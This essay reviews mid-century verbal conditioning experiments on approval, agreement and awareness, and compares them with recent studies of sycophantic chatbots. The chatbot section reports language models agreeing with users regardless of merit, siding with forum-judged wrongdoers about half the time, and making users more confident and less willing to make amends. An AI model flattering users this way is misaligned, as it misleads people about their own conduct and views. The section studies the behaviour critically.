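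A tape would also miss the nods and smiles that counted as agreement, so a full record of Verplanck's conversations would have needed a camera pointed at the student. In one study that Rosnow and Rosenthal describe, researchers filmed experimenters working with their participants. Twelve per cent of the experimenters ever smiled at the men, and 70 per cent smiled at the women. The experimenters had not set out to reinforce anything, but their smiles affected how people responded.

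Another solution is to choose a response that takes less judgement to identify. Observers are less likely to disagree about who spoke next than about what counts as an opinion. In *The operant conditioning of conversation*, Levin and Shapiro (1962) tried to control the order in which members of a group spoke by reinforcing some speakers and not others. The results of all four experiments were consistent with such control. This supports the idea that reinforcement can affect conversation, but the experiments concerned turn-taking and don't show whether agreement makes people voice more opinions.

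### Chatbots that agree with everything

The agreeable friend in Verplanck's experiment is like a sycophantic chatbot, and the speaker is like its user. The experiment is therefore most relevant to how such a chatbot affects people.

Chatbots are less selective than Verplanck's students, who agreed with any opinion but said nothing after other remarks. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks whether films are getting longer, or whether it is just him. A chatbot is likely to agree that they are. It is also likely to agree with a user who asks whether films are getting shorter.

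*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on how this kind of agreement affects political views, with 3,285 people, four political topics and four language models. According to Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*, people first said how far they supported gun control, for example, and how certain they were. They then talked to a chatbot instructed to validate their beliefs, one instructed to challenge them, or one without special instructions. The chatbots were assigned at random, so differences between the groups are unlikely to reflect differences in the people.

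Rathje and colleagues concluded that people like sycophantic chatbots but fail to recognize the sycophancy, and that the resulting "echo chambers" may make attitudes more extreme and people overconfident. According to PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*, people enjoyed the conversations because of the validation. The work was a preprint and not yet peer-reviewed when PsyPost covered it. Failing to recognize sycophancy resembles the reaction of Verplanck's speakers, who found nothing odd about their friend's agreement, but it is not the same as being unable to report a contingency. A user can know that the chatbot agreed with him and still think it did so because he was right.

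The chatbot without special instructions is a useful but not neutral comparison, because ordinary chatbots already tend to agree. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested eleven language models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had voted that all of these writers were in the wrong, but the models sided with them 51 per cent of the time on average.

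Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments on how such replies affect people. In the first two, a total of 1,605 participants imagined themselves in one of four quarrels from the forum and read a reply that either supported what they had done or sided with the forum. In the third, which was closer to ordinary use, 800 participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot over eight turns. Afterwards, participants rated how far they had been in the right and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The figures compare participants who received sycophantic replies with those who did not.

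| | Feeling "in the right" | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, first experiment | about 62% higher | about 28% lower |
| Imagined quarrel, second experiment | about 43% higher | about 21% lower |
| Real conflict, live chat | about 25% higher | about 10% lower |

The effects were smallest for real conflicts. People may be harder to sway about their own quarrels because they know much more about them than about a story they have just read, though the experiments differed in other ways too. People who say they are willing to apologise also may not do so.

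It is difficult to say how much of the effect came from agreement, because people in the imagined quarrels read either a supportive reply or one that took the other side. Criticism may have caused part of the gap by making people less sure of themselves. A group that read no reply, or a reply that discussed the quarrel without judging it, would have separated the effect of agreement from that of criticism. Verplanck included a period in which the listener hardly responded, so he could at least compare agreement with its absence.

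In the first experiment, Cheng and colleagues also varied the tone of the replies, making some warm and human-like and others neutral and machine-like. In the second, they told some participants that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI system. Neither change made a significant difference to how strongly people felt they were in the right or how willing they were to make amends. In Solley and Long's experiments, by contrast, "uh-huh" failed when a colleague said it too loudly. Cheng and colleagues did find that the more objective people thought the adviser was, the more a supportive reply convinced them that they were in the right.

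This suggests that people treated the reply as a judgement on the case. Psychologists had argued over whether a word like "right" worked in the older experiments by pleasing people or by informing them. Telling someone that he behaved well in a quarrel may do both, but if it only pleased him, the adviser's objectivity should hardly matter. Someone who becomes more confident after an apparently fair adviser takes his side has responded to evidence, even if it is bad evidence, so conditioning isn't needed to explain the change.

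The chatbot experiments also don't test conditioning as Verplanck's did. His students agreed after opinions and said nothing after other remarks, so opinions could become more common because they brought agreement. A chatbot that supports the user throughout does not favour one kind of remark over another, so there is no response class and no contingency for the user to notice or miss. Verplanck also counted how often people said "I think", whereas Rathje and colleagues studied how extreme and confident people became, and Cheng and colleagues studied how people judged their own conduct.

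Both findings could therefore be true of the same conversation. A user may voice more opinions because the chatbot keeps responding to them, and grow more certain of each one because the chatbot keeps saying it is right. But in both cases the approval goes to whatever view the person already holds. Testing whether approval can change someone's view requires a listener who approves of only one side of a question.

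## Can approval make people agree?

Hildum and Brown tested this by telephone in 1956. They interviewed students about a policy of their university and approved only of answers on one side of the question, saying "good" to some students and "mm-hmm" to others. "Good" shifted the answers towards that side, but "mm-hmm" did not.

This is closer to sycophancy than Verplanck's finding that people voice more opinions when a listener agrees with them, because here approval affected which side people took. A full parallel would require evidence from the same people that they agreed more, that approval was the cause, and that they could not report what the approval depended on. Most of the closest experiments, which ran from the 1950s to the 1970s, have good evidence of increased agreement and fair evidence that approval caused it, but none establishes all three.

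The failure of "mm-hmm" is a little surprising, since Greenspoon's volunteers said more plural nouns when they heard it. But people also say "mm-hmm" on the telephone to show that they are still there, and a respondent who can't see the interviewer has no nod or smile to help him interpret it. "Good" is harder to misunderstand. Opinions may also be harder to influence than word choice, because a student usually has reasons for his view of a university policy and none for saying "tables" instead of "table". One comparison on one topic can't show whether either explanation is right. More than ten years later, Kennedy (1967), in *A comparison of the reinforcing value of five stimuli conditions*, still found no study designed to rank the usual signs of approval by strength.

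A bigger problem is that people can change their answers without changing their minds. A student who senses that the interviewer likes the policy may praise it on the phone and still think what he thought before. Approval would then have caused more agreement, but the student would have known what he was doing.

### After the telephone call

Insko (1965) dealt with part of this problem by asking students about the same topic again later, in a different setting. An interviewer telephoned students in Hawaii and read them a series of statements about a local festival. The interviewer expressed approval of favourable answers from some students and unfavourable answers from others. About a week later, the students filled in a questionnaire in class that included a few questions about the festival among questions on other issues. According to Thaver, those who had received approval for favourable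 answers still tended to favour the festival.

Nobody said "good" to the students in the classroom, and the questionnaire had no obvious connection with the call. A student who had only been polite to the interviewer had no reason to give the same opinion on the questionnaire, so the result suggests that approval had affected more than politeness. But it may not have strengthened the opinion directly. A student who had praised the festival on the phone may have remembered doing so and wanted to be consistent, or may have concluded that the festival was popular because the interviewer seemed to like it.

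Other attempts to show that such changes carry over had mixed results. Thaver describes an experiment by Singer (1960) in which people reinforced for pro-democratic answers on one set of questions also gave more of them on a related set, without further reinforcement. Wimsatt and Vestre (1963) conditioned people's answers to personality-test items about introversion, but found no change on a temperament questionnaire that normally gives similar results. Rogers (1960) got people to say more good things about themselves, but found no difference on personality tests afterwards. Perhaps people's views of themselves are harder to shift than their views of a festival, because they have far more evidence about themselves.

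Insko's experiment is the best evidence from this period that approval can change an opinion and that the change can outlast the conversation, but it provides no evidence about awareness. Thaver's thesis was about awareness, and Insko sat on the committee that examined it. Yet the thesis cites his result only as evidence that conditioning carries over to new settings, and gives no measure of what his respondents could report. Thaver's own experiment found conditioning in students who could not report the contingency, but the conditioned response was the use of hostile or neutral verbs, which is unrelated to agreement.

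### What "good" tells the respondent

In these interviews, the interviewer never states an opinion. The respondent can only agree with her if he has some idea of what she thinks, and her approval is his main clue. In Insko and Cialdini's two-factor account from 1969, hearing "good" shows the respondent what the interviewer thinks and also makes him like her. He then moves towards her opinion, as people often do with someone they like.

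The account makes a different prediction from the idea that approval simply strengthens whatever it follows. Ostrom and Goldstein explain in *Reinforcement and prior information in the judgment of others’ attitudes* that, on this account, people should change more when they see a larger gap between their own view and that of a likable interviewer. Suppose two respondents rate a proposal from 1 to 11, where 11 is most favourable. Carol starts at 4 and David at 8, and both decide from the interviewer's remarks that she is at about 9. Carol sees a gap of five points and David a gap of one, so on this account Carol should move further. But David gives more favourable answers to begin with and therefore hears "good" more often. If each "good" strengthened the answer before it, David should change more, at least until he reached the top of the scale.

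Ostrom and Goldstein pointed out that earlier experiments had not measured the gap or compared it with the amount of change. In 1970 they tested the first step of the account, that people infer an interviewer's opinion from when the interviewer says "good". The respondents were 90 women from an introductory psychology course, and the interviewer was a man who posed as another volunteer. The topic was pay television.

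The man was friendly in the waiting room. Each woman then filled in a questionnaire about herself and her opinions, and received what she thought was his. The experimenter had forged it to match hers on eight of ten self-descriptions and six of seven opinions, because people tend to like those who resemble them. The remaining opinion was about pay television. A third of the women read that the man was extremely favourable to pay television, a third read that he was extremely unfavourable, and the rest received a questionnaire without that item. The women who read his opinion also had to write it down, so they could not overlook it.

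The man became the interviewer through a rigged draw. He read out twelve statements about pay television, and the woman said whether she agreed or disagreed with each one, and whether clearly or slightly. Half the statements were favourable to pay television and half were unfavourable. If the man was reinforcing the favourable side, he said "good" when she agreed with a favourable statement, such as "Pay television would bring better films" (an invented example), or disagreed with an unfavourable one, such as "Pay television would only make broadcasters richer". The procedure therefore rewarded taking one side of the question rather than saying yes, since a woman who agreed with everything would have heard "good" six times out of twelve, whichever side he was reinforcing.

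The women thought the man more favourable to pay television if he had said "good" to favourable answers than if he had said it to unfavourable ones, even when they had already read his opinion and copied it out. This comparison is relative, so women who had read that he opposed pay television may still have thought him an opponent, but less opposed than he had claimed.

This result is harder to attribute to the interviewer's expectations than Verplanck's result, because Verplanck's students knew everything about the experiment they were running. Here, the interviewer did not know what each woman had read about his opinion, and he learned which answers to reinforce only when he began the interview. A partition hid his face. His tone of voice could still have given the women clues, but saying "good" only to answers on one side would have more or less revealed his opinion anyway.

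The account also depends on people liking the interviewer, but Ostrom and Goldstein made the man likable to everyone, so their experiment could not show what difference liking makes. In Gardiner's *The Effects of Perceived Audience Response on Speaker Attitudes* (1969), students gave persuasive speeches to an audience that included 13 people trained to respond favourably or unfavourably without speaking. Speakers who thought the response was favourable rated both the audience and their own speeches higher. This supports the claim that approval makes people think well of whoever gives it. It doesn't show that they also adopt that person's opinions, because the audience only responded to the speakers' arguments and put forward no opinions of its own.

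Goldman reinforced 80 students for favourable opinions about college sports, and varied how far away the interviewer stood and whether the interviewer looked at them. Opinions changed less when the interviewer stood close and avoided eye contact. Goldman explained this with the two-factor account, since an interviewer who stands too close and avoids eye contact is hard to like.

The same result fits the simpler idea that approval strengthens what it follows. "Good" from an unpleasant person may be a weak reinforcer. An interviewer whom people actively disliked would make a better test. If respondents are moving towards or away from a person's opinion, "good" from someone they dislike might push them towards the opposite opinion, whereas a weak reinforcer would leave their opinions unchanged.

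Liking seems to matter less when no opinion is involved, since Simkins could condition pronoun use even in people he had berated. This is consistent with the two-factor account, which is about attitudes. Pronoun use doesn't involve a position that an interviewer could favour, as a question about pay television does.

### Knowing the interviewer's opinion

If the two-factor account is right, respondents must learn something from the interviewer's approval, but they need not learn the contingency. A man might finish a telephone call certain that the interviewer loved the festival but unable to say how he knew, because he hadn't noticed that she said "good" only after favourable answers. People often form impressions of others without knowing what produced them, and may attribute them to a tone of voice.

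He might also say only, "She agreed with me," which is part of the rule. If an experimenter asked whether he had noticed anything odd, he would not mention even that. Ostrom and Goldstein asked their respondents what they had taken "good" to mean, which is a better question for this purpose. But their experiment concerned what people believed about the interviewer, so it doesn't show that anyone's opinion changed without awareness.

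Psychologists had also claimed to condition attitudes without awareness by pairing neutral words with pleasant or unpleasant ones, a method that involved no approval. Page (1969) describes two studies that challenged this claim, one of them by Insko and Oakes (1966). In these studies, people answered a longer questionnaire afterwards, and conditioning was strongly related to awareness. Insko and Oakes, who also studied approval, therefore had reason to be cautious.

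### Agreeing with a group

In experiments published in 1965 and 1966, Norman Endler directly reinforced people for agreeing or disagreeing with a group's judgements. These experiments are closer to everyday agreement than the telephone interviews, because people knew the group's answer before giving their own and did not have to guess it from signs of approval.

Endler, Minden and North (1973), in *The effects of reinforcement and social approval on conforming behaviour*, used a similar design with 72 male and 72 female college students. The researchers made up the group's answers. They reinforced one set of students for agreeing with the group and another for disagreeing, and did not reinforce a third. Students reinforced for agreeing conformed most, those reinforced for disagreeing conformed least, and the third set fell in between.

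The design is strong because it includes students who received no reinforcement. People often go along with a group anyway, and these students show how much they do so under group pressure alone. Reinforcement accounts for the difference between them and the students reinforced for agreeing. Approval also made students more independent when it followed disagreement, so it doesn't simply put people in an agreeable mood.

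It is less clear whether the reinforcer was approval. The researchers called the two reinforced conditions "true-agree" and "true-disagree", which suggests that students learned that their answer had been correct. Someone who learns that he was right the first ten times he sided with the group has good reason to side with it on the eleventh question. He agrees more because he has been given evidence that the group is reliable, though the evidence is false, and he could probably explain this if asked.

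The students' personality scores give this reading some further support. Half the students had scored high on a need for social approval and half had scored low. If people conformed to please, the high scorers should have conformed much more, but they conformed only slightly more. Endler and colleagues suggested that reinforcement mattered more than the wish for approval. They also found that women conformed more than men. Their explanation was that the students had learned socially which answers to give, which could happen with or without knowing the rule. Agreement clearly increased in the experiment, but the reinforcer may have been information instead of approval, and the experiment did not show that the students were unaware.

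### Reaching a conclusion together

Oakes, Droge and August (1961) tested whether reinforcement could determine what people conclude from a discussion. As Thaver describes the experiment, groups read a case study of a patient and discussed three possible explanations of his behaviour. In each group, the experimenters picked one explanation and reinforced every favourable comment about it and every unfavourable comment about the other two. Afterwards, each person privately chose the explanation that seemed best. People tended to choose the one the experimenters had favoured in their group.

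The experimenters reinforced different explanations in different groups, and people chose each of the three more often where it had been reinforced. If one explanation had simply been more convincing than the others, it would have been the most popular in every group. People also made their choices alone and without further reinforcement, so they were not just repeating a remark that the experimenters had approved a moment earlier.

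But it is hard to say whose behaviour the experimenters had conditioned. A group member who hardly spoke might have heard the others receive approval whenever they spoke up for the first explanation, and chosen it at the end. Her choice couldn't be a strengthened response, because nobody had reinforced anything she said. She would either have been persuaded by the discussion, which reinforcement had tilted towards that explanation, or have concluded that the experimenters knew the answer. The talkative members could have reasoned the same way, since a case study invites people to look for the correct diagnosis, and they would naturally treat a psychologist's approval as a hint.

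Members of a group also influence one another. If reinforcement changes one persuasive speaker's opinion, three or four listeners may follow him, and several opinions will have changed although reinforcement directly changed only one. The distinction matters here because only the direct effect resembles conditioning. It might not matter much in a real committee, where a chairman who nods at one side will get his way whether he influences members directly or through each other.

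Thaver cites this experiment, like Insko's, as evidence that conditioning carries over, and again reports no measure of awareness. So there is still no evidence here that people could not report the contingency, or that reinforcement acted on each person's own remarks. It would have been easy to check whether people could report the contingency. Anyone who noticed that the experimenters liked the first explanation would have been more likely to say so if asked which explanation the experimenters seemed to prefer than if asked about the purpose of the study.

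### Persuading someone else

One later experiment, reported in Smith's *Attitude modification and duration of persistence* (1973), did ask people what they knew. Smith told 60 psychology students that they would act as experimenters, and that a good experimenter can influence how his subject responds. Each was to get another student to think better of labour unions, using only the way he read out pairs of opposite adjectives. The other student was working for Smith and gave ratings fixed in advance. His ratings rose on four of the eight adjective pairs, as if the persuasion was working, and stayed the same on the other four.

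The students then rated unions themselves, supposedly for a future study. They gave higher ratings on the four pairs where they had seemed to succeed than on the four where they had failed. The difference can't be explained by people becoming more convinced of what they argue, because the students had tried equally hard on all eight pairs. Reading the pairs out seven times worked no better than reading them three times. The change was fading when students returned after two weeks, and it was gone after four.

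Smith's experiment resembles the missing case because the students ended up agreeing with the person they were supposed to be influencing, and a questionnaire indicated that they did not know the experiment's real purpose. However, nobody had approved of anything they said about unions. The reinforcer was their own apparent success, and they could also learn what the other student thought from his ratings. A student who saw him come to think that unions were good might have followed his example without any conditioning.

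Smith's students could also believe the whole cover story and still know which ratings had gone up. They almost certainly knew, since their task was to raise those ratings.

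## How can one tell whether a speaker knew?

Experimenters usually questioned the speaker after the last word or sentence, then classed him as aware or unaware. The result depended greatly on the questions. A speaker who believes he has just taken a vocabulary test will probably say "vocabulary" if asked only "What do you think this was about?", even if he also noticed that the experimenter murmured after some words and guessed which ones.

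### Short interviews and long ones

Greenspoon's interview was short and general. According to *The Effect of Response Class and Inter-Trial Activity on Verbal Operant Conditioning* (Dixon, 1966), Greenspoon discarded the speakers whose answers showed that they knew the contingency and analysed the others. Any speaker who had understood the contingency without mentioning it therefore stayed in the unaware group, and their extra plural nouns counted in that group's results.

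In 1961 Levin tested how many aware speakers a short interview misses. He worked under Charles Spielberger, a leading critic of conditioning without awareness. Levin used sentence cards like Taffel's and asked 60 speakers a few general questions of the usual kind, then a longer, more specific set. Bulgarella reports that the general questions identified three aware speakers and the specific ones another 16.

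When Levin removed only the three speakers whom the short interview had identified as aware, the others appeared to have learned without awareness, but when he removed all 19 aware speakers, the remaining 41 showed no learning as a group. Some speakers reported noticing that "good" followed one of the two reinforced pronouns but not the other, and they increased their use only of the one they had noticed.

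Other experimenters adopted the long interview and mostly agreed with Levin. Spielberger and DeNike repeated Greenspoon's experiment in 1962 and found that unaware speakers said no more plural nouns than a control group. They attributed Greenspoon's result to his short interview and to his groups having said plural nouns at different rates before reinforcement began. In the same year, Paul, Eriksen and Humphreys tried a much stronger reinforcer than a murmur. They kept people in a chamber at 105°F (about 41°C) and gave them a puff of cool air whenever they made a certain movement, such as one of the mouth. Nearly everyone wanted the air, but only those who were aware made the movement more often.

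Crowne and colleagues, by contrast, asked just five brief questions in 1961, excluded the speakers they judged aware, and still found conditioning. So laboratories disagreed partly because they interviewed speakers differently.

Researchers also disagreed about how good an answer had to be to count as awareness. In *Some observations on the reinforcement of verbal operants*, Wilson and Verplanck asked speakers to tell all they could about the experiment, and reported what everyone said instead of discarding those who knew too much. Of 14 speakers, 12 mentioned the murmurs or the writing. Six named the reinforced class correctly, two named part of it or something related, and four said nothing about it. An experimenter could therefore report 12 speakers as aware if awareness meant noticing the reinforcer, eight if it meant having at least a rough idea of the class, or six if it meant naming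 the class exactly.

The question at Harvard was very vague, so vague questions alone don't explain why Greenspoon's speakers failed to report the sounds. Perhaps students talk more freely to a fellow student in their own room. But Greenspoon had also excluded the people whose answers would have resembled those of the best-informed Harvard speakers.

Exact answers were rarer in the second Harvard experiment, on words about travel or living things. Thirteen of the 15 speakers mentioned the reinforcer, but only three could name the class. Five others came close, with answers such as "geographic locations" for travel. One speaker said he knew the experimenter liked cities, states and countries, "and so I said them". He had the experimenter's rule wrong. If a strict interviewer had classed him as unaware for that reason, his place names would have counted as evidence that people can learn without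 awareness.

### A wrong rule that earns approval

Don Dulany found the same kind of answer when he repeated Greenspoon's experiment in 1961. In Dixon's account, none of the speakers could say that approval followed plural nouns, so they were all unaware by Greenspoon's test. But 34 of them thought the experimenter was studying their associations, and 11 of the 34 added that approval came when they stayed within the same category of words.

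Those 11 speakers showed the most conditioning. The speakers who mentioned associations but did not connect them with approval showed a moderate amount, and those with no hypothesis showed no more than the control group.

Believing that one should stay in a category is a correlated hypothesis, a wrong rule that still gets reinforced because it overlaps with the right one. Suppose the experimenter says "mm-hmm" after plural nouns, and Helen happens to say "rubies". She hears "mm-hmm" and concludes that he likes jewels. People who are listing things tend to keep the same grammatical form, so she is much more likely to continue with "diamonds" than "diamond". "Diamonds" and then "emeralds" each bring another "mm-hmm", and nothing so far could show her that he is approving of the plurals rather than the jewels.

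If she moves on to furniture and says "table", he says nothing. She infers that he doesn't want furniture and tries something else. In effect, she stays with a subject when he approves and changes it when he is silent.

Suppose the next word is plural 80 per cent of the time when Helen stays with a subject after a plural, and 10 per cent of the time when she changes the subject. If she always changed the subject, 10 per cent of her words would be plural, but following her rule would raise the share to about a third. In a typical run of 30 words, 10 would be plural. Eight of those would be followed by another plural, as would two of the other 20, so the share would stay at 10 in 30. Her rule would therefore more than triple her use of plural nouns, even though she never thinks about grammar.

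She could also explain what she was doing. An interviewer would hear her talk about jewels and furniture, find no mention of "plural nouns" in her answer, and record her as unaware.

Dulany's result is awkward for Greenspoon because it offers an ordinary explanation for a mysterious effect. But it doesn't fully explain why the group that mentioned associations without connecting them to approval still showed some conditioning. Speakers who were merely giving associations should have produced longer runs of singular nouns as well as plurals, since they had no reason to move away from a singular noun like "table". Some of them may have had a vague idea about the approval that they did not express, or approval may have affected them without any idea at all. We can't tell which from the interview.

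An older experiment may have had the same problem. In 1955 Philbrick and Postman read out words, and people replied to each with a number. The right number was always one less than the number of letters, so it was five for "garden". Bulgarella notes that people who could not state this rule still improved, though they always did worse than those who eventually found it. Anyone who had noticed only that longer words went with bigger numbers would have improved in the same way.

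### Two requirements for a test of awareness

Shanks and St. John (1994), in *Characteristics of dissociable human learning systems*, responded to these difficulties with two requirements for any claim of unconscious learning. The information criterion requires the test of awareness to cover the knowledge that changed the person's behaviour. The sensitivity criterion requires the test to be able to detect all the relevant conscious knowledge the person has.

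Greenspoon's interview fell short of both. He looked for knowledge of plural nouns when some speakers were probably relying on knowledge of categories, and his few general questions could easily have missed people who did know about plurals. These faults need different remedies, because asking Helen twenty questions about grammar would be thorough but would still miss what she knew about jewels.

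Shanks and St. John found the same weakness in an experiment by Svartdal (1991). People heard a short burst of clicks and had to press a button the same number of times. They believed feedback depended on getting the number right, but it depended on how fast they pressed. Their speed changed as the feedback required, yet their answers to a questionnaire gave no sign that they knew speed mattered. Shanks and St. John suggested that someone might have learned that a certain hand position brought more feedback. If that position made pressing faster, the belief would be correct, though incomplete, and would change the person's speed without his thinking about speed.

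Nobody showed that Svartdal's participants believed anything of the kind, and Shanks and St. John admitted that their objection was an afterthought. A determined critic can nearly always imagine some wrong rule that would have worked. Dulany's case against Greenspoon is stronger because his speakers stated their rule themselves, and those who stated it changed the most. Shanks and St. John slightly overstate this when they say that he "proved" what his speakers were thinking. Eleven people described a rule after the session, which is good evidence, but not proof, that they had it in mind earlier.

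Shanks and St. John recommend meeting the sensitivity criterion by making the awareness test as similar as possible to the task. A speaker working through Taffel's cards has the pronouns in front of him and has just heard "good". In the interview the cards are gone, and he must recall the session unaided. People also recognise things they can't recall. In a memory experiment by Nelson (1978), recognition tests detected items that free recall had missed, but never the reverse. A speaker may also keep a half-formed idea to himself because he thinks the interviewer wants a complete rule.

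Dixon's own interview, which he modelled on a later one by Dulany, shows what a more careful set of questions looks like. His speakers saw two verbs on each card and gave the past tense of one of them, and he said "good" after verbs of a certain kind, such as those ending in "-ed". Afterwards he asked them five main questions:

1. Had they noticed whether he said anything?
2. Did it seem random, or did it follow something they did?
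3. Did "good" seem to have any purpose or significance?
4. Was there anything they thought they were supposed to say, or not say, in order to be correct?
5. How had they gone about choosing a verb, and did they have a plan?

The speakers wrote down each answer before hearing the next question and could not go back to change it. They could tell from the third question that "good" was worth noticing, but a speaker who first thought about it then could not revise his first answer to match.

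Two judges then graded the answers rather than marking them right or wrong. If Dixon had been reinforcing verbs that end in "-ed", a speaker who thought Dixon wanted longer words got credit for a correlated hypothesis. A simple division into aware and unaware would have grouped that speaker with someone who had noticed nothing.

*Awareness in Verbal Conditioning* reports an experiment of Taffel's type that replaced the interview with a new objective test of awareness, designed to avoid the usual criticisms of interviews. Again, only the aware speakers improved.

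### What a few mistakes can do to an average

Even a moderately flawed interview can produce a false result. Suppose 100 people take part in an experiment. Forty work out the contingency, and each of them then uses the reinforced words ten more times than before. The other 60 never work it out and don't use the words any more often, so nobody has learned without awareness.

Suppose the interviewer misses ten of the 40 aware people. He then labels 70 people unaware, including these ten, who gained 10 points each. The group's average gain is 100 ÷ 70, or about 1.4 points. He may well report that unaware people learned a little and aware people learned much more.

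| Interview | People labelled unaware | Aware people among them | Average gain of those labelled unaware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses nobody | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Misses 10 of the aware | 70 | 10 | 1.4 |
| Misses 30 of the aware | 90 | 30 | 3.3 |
| Toss of a coin for each person | 50 | 20 | 4.0 |

An interview that is worse at detecting awareness makes unconscious learning appear more impressive. If the experimenter classified people by tossing a coin instead of asking questions, he would expect the "unaware" half to gain an average of 4 points, the same as the whole group.

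Levin's short interview missed 16 of the 19 people whom the two interviews together identified as aware. If each of those 19 had gained 10 points and everyone else none, the 57 people classed as unaware by the short interview would have gained 2.8 points on average.

Shanks (2016), in *Regressive research*, shows that the problem arises whenever researchers measure awareness imperfectly, select people with low scores afterwards and treat those scores as accurate, even if the interviewing was careful. He traces the practice back more than a century and cites a count of at least 31 verbal conditioning experiments in the 1950s alone that divided people into aware and unaware.

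A low score on an awareness test can mean that a person knows little or was unlucky. People picked for their low scores will disproportionately include unlucky ones, so on average they know more than their scores indicate. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Shanks simulated 200 people whose awareness scores and task performance both depended on the same conscious knowledge, plus random error, with no unconscious learning. Yet the people who scored zero or below on awareness had an average performance of 64, compared with 101 for the whole group and zero for someone who had learned nothing.

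Shanks then checked real data from an experiment in which 40 people searched for a letter T among Ls. Some layouts came up repeatedly, and people found the T faster in these. In a later test they saw the layouts without the T and had to say which quarter of the screen it belonged in. Fourteen people did no better than chance in the first half of that test, and the usual method would have classed them as unaware. If they had been unaware, they should have stayed at chance in the second half. Nine of them did better, two did worse and three scored the same, and the fourteen as a group were no longer at chance.

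Many awareness tests are also too short, or include too few people, to detect awareness reliably. Shanks describes a study in which he, Vadillo and Konstantinidis pooled 67 experiments on the same kind of search task. The original researchers had concluded that participants were unaware of the repeated layouts because scores on the awareness tests did not differ significantly from chance. The pooled scores were above chance by 0.16 of a standard deviation, a small but clear effect. The average power of the tests was about 0.2, so a typical test would miss real awareness about four times in five.

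This criticism also applies to Levin. The 41 speakers left in his unaware group showed no learning, but a small real effect may not show up in a small group. Anyone who doesn't accept a null result on an awareness test as proof of ignorance should be just as cautious about a null result on conditioning.

Psychologists still disagree about how much of the evidence for unconscious processes can be explained by regression to the mean. Sklar, Goldstein and Hassin argued in *Regression to the Mean Does Not Explain Away Nonconscious Processing* (2021) that Shanks had overestimated the size of the effect, and supported this with their own simulations. *The Pervasive Problem of Post Hoc Data Selection*, a reply to them, defends the concern about regression. In *Avoiding pitfalls*, Leganes-Fonteneau, Scott and colleagues (2021) propose a compromise in which researchers may still select unaware people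 afterwards, but only if a statistical measure called a Bayes factor gives positive evidence that a person knew nothing, rather than just a lack of evidence that they knew something.

Shanks's remedy is to measure awareness twice, using one measure to choose the unaware people and the other to estimate how much they know. The verbal conditioning experiments of the 1950s were vulnerable to the effect, whatever its size, because most of them had only one interview, often a short one.

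### When the question supplies the answer

All of this favours long interviews with pointed questions, but such questions can themselves make a speaker aware of the contingency. A speaker asked whether he noticed that the experimenter said "good" whenever he began with "I" may think back, remember a few occasions and sincerely answer yes. He may still have been unaware of it ten minutes earlier, while he was making up the sentences.

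Greenspoon made this objection in 1963, in reply to Spielberger and DeNike. According to Dixon, Greenspoon thought that questions after the session might lead people to review what they had said. Only those who had been conditioned would find a pattern. Awareness and conditioning would then occur together because the conditioning had produced the awareness.

Suppose that, in the imaginary experiment with 100 people, approval works automatically on 40 of them, who gain 10 points each without noticing anything, and has no effect on the other 60. A pointed interview then prompts the 40 to look back and describe the pattern. The experimenter finds 40 aware people who gained 10 points each and 60 unaware people who gained nothing. He would have got the same figures if the 40 had worked out the rule at the start and followed it on purpose.

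Levin's speakers who knew about only one pronoun fit both accounts. They may have used "I" more often because they had noticed that it brought approval, or they may have begun using it more without noticing, and identified only "I" when they looked back during questioning. The same doubt applies to Dulany's 11 speakers. A person who had begun listing jewels without noticing could easily describe this afterwards as a rule he had been following.

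There is good evidence that questions asked during a task can change what people know. Shanks and St. John describe an experiment by Baeyens and colleagues (1990) in which people saw neutral pictures, each followed by one they liked or disliked. When the researchers tested awareness only at the end, people seemed to be aware of 18 per cent of the pairings. When the researchers also asked them throughout what kind of picture they expected next, the figure was 77 per cent. The questions meant to measure awareness had directed people's attention to the pairings. Similarly, DiVesta and Blake found in 1959 that telling people to look for a principle in Philbrick and Postman's number task made them more aware of the principle and better at the task.

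Reports of awareness can also change while behaviour stays the same. Dixon mentions an experiment by Moss (1963) in which instructions encouraging or discouraging awareness affected how aware people appeared in the interview but had no effect on conditioning. If that result is right, an interview score partly reflects how the experimenter prepared people to answer.

Even so, the short interview certainly missed people. Sixteen more of Levin's speakers could say something about the contingency once he asked about it directly. It is hard to believe that they all worked it out during the questioning, because the task was simple and the experimenter had been saying "good" to them face to face. The number who knew during the session is probably between the three found by the short interview and the 19 found by the two interviews combined, but questioning people afterward cannot establish the exact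 number.

Another way is to ask people during the session. In an experiment by Lovibond (1992), people saw pictures, one of which was followed by an electric shock, and moved a pointer throughout to show how strongly they expected a shock. Shanks and St. John thought this unlikely to draw special attention to the link between picture and shock, because people were asked only about the shock. Those who gave no sign of knowing the link, either with the pointer or in an interview afterwards, also showed no conditioning.

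The method is harder to apply to speech. A person can expect a shock without wondering what he did to cause it, but approval follows something he has chosen to say. If an experimenter keeps asking him how likely the next "good" is, he will soon start wondering what prompts it.

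## Did people change only after working out what was wanted?

In 1964 DeNike, who had worked with Spielberger to repeat Greenspoon's experiment, found a less leading way to question speakers during the session. The speakers wrote down their thoughts about the experiment after each block of words, so someone who had noticed nothing could write that he was running out of words. DeNike could then compare the block in which a person first wrote down the rule with the block in which they began to say more of the reinforced words.

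People who wrote down the rule first improved in the same block in which they wrote it down, and people who never wrote it down did not improve.

Spielberger and DeNike built a wider argument on such results in 1966. If a murmur strengthens whatever it follows, people who hear enough murmurs should improve even if they never see the pattern. If a murmur is a clue, only people who work out the rule and want the approval should improve, and they should do so when they work it out. William Brewer extended this second, cognitive account to human conditioning in general in a 1974 review.

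### Sudden and gradual improvement

A group's average can rise smoothly even when nobody in it improves gradually. Each of the four invented speakers below says 4 reinforced words per block until working out the rule, and 12 per block after that.

| Speaker | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Block 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alan | 4 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Beth | 4 | 4 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
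| Carl | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 12 |
| Dora | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| Average | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |

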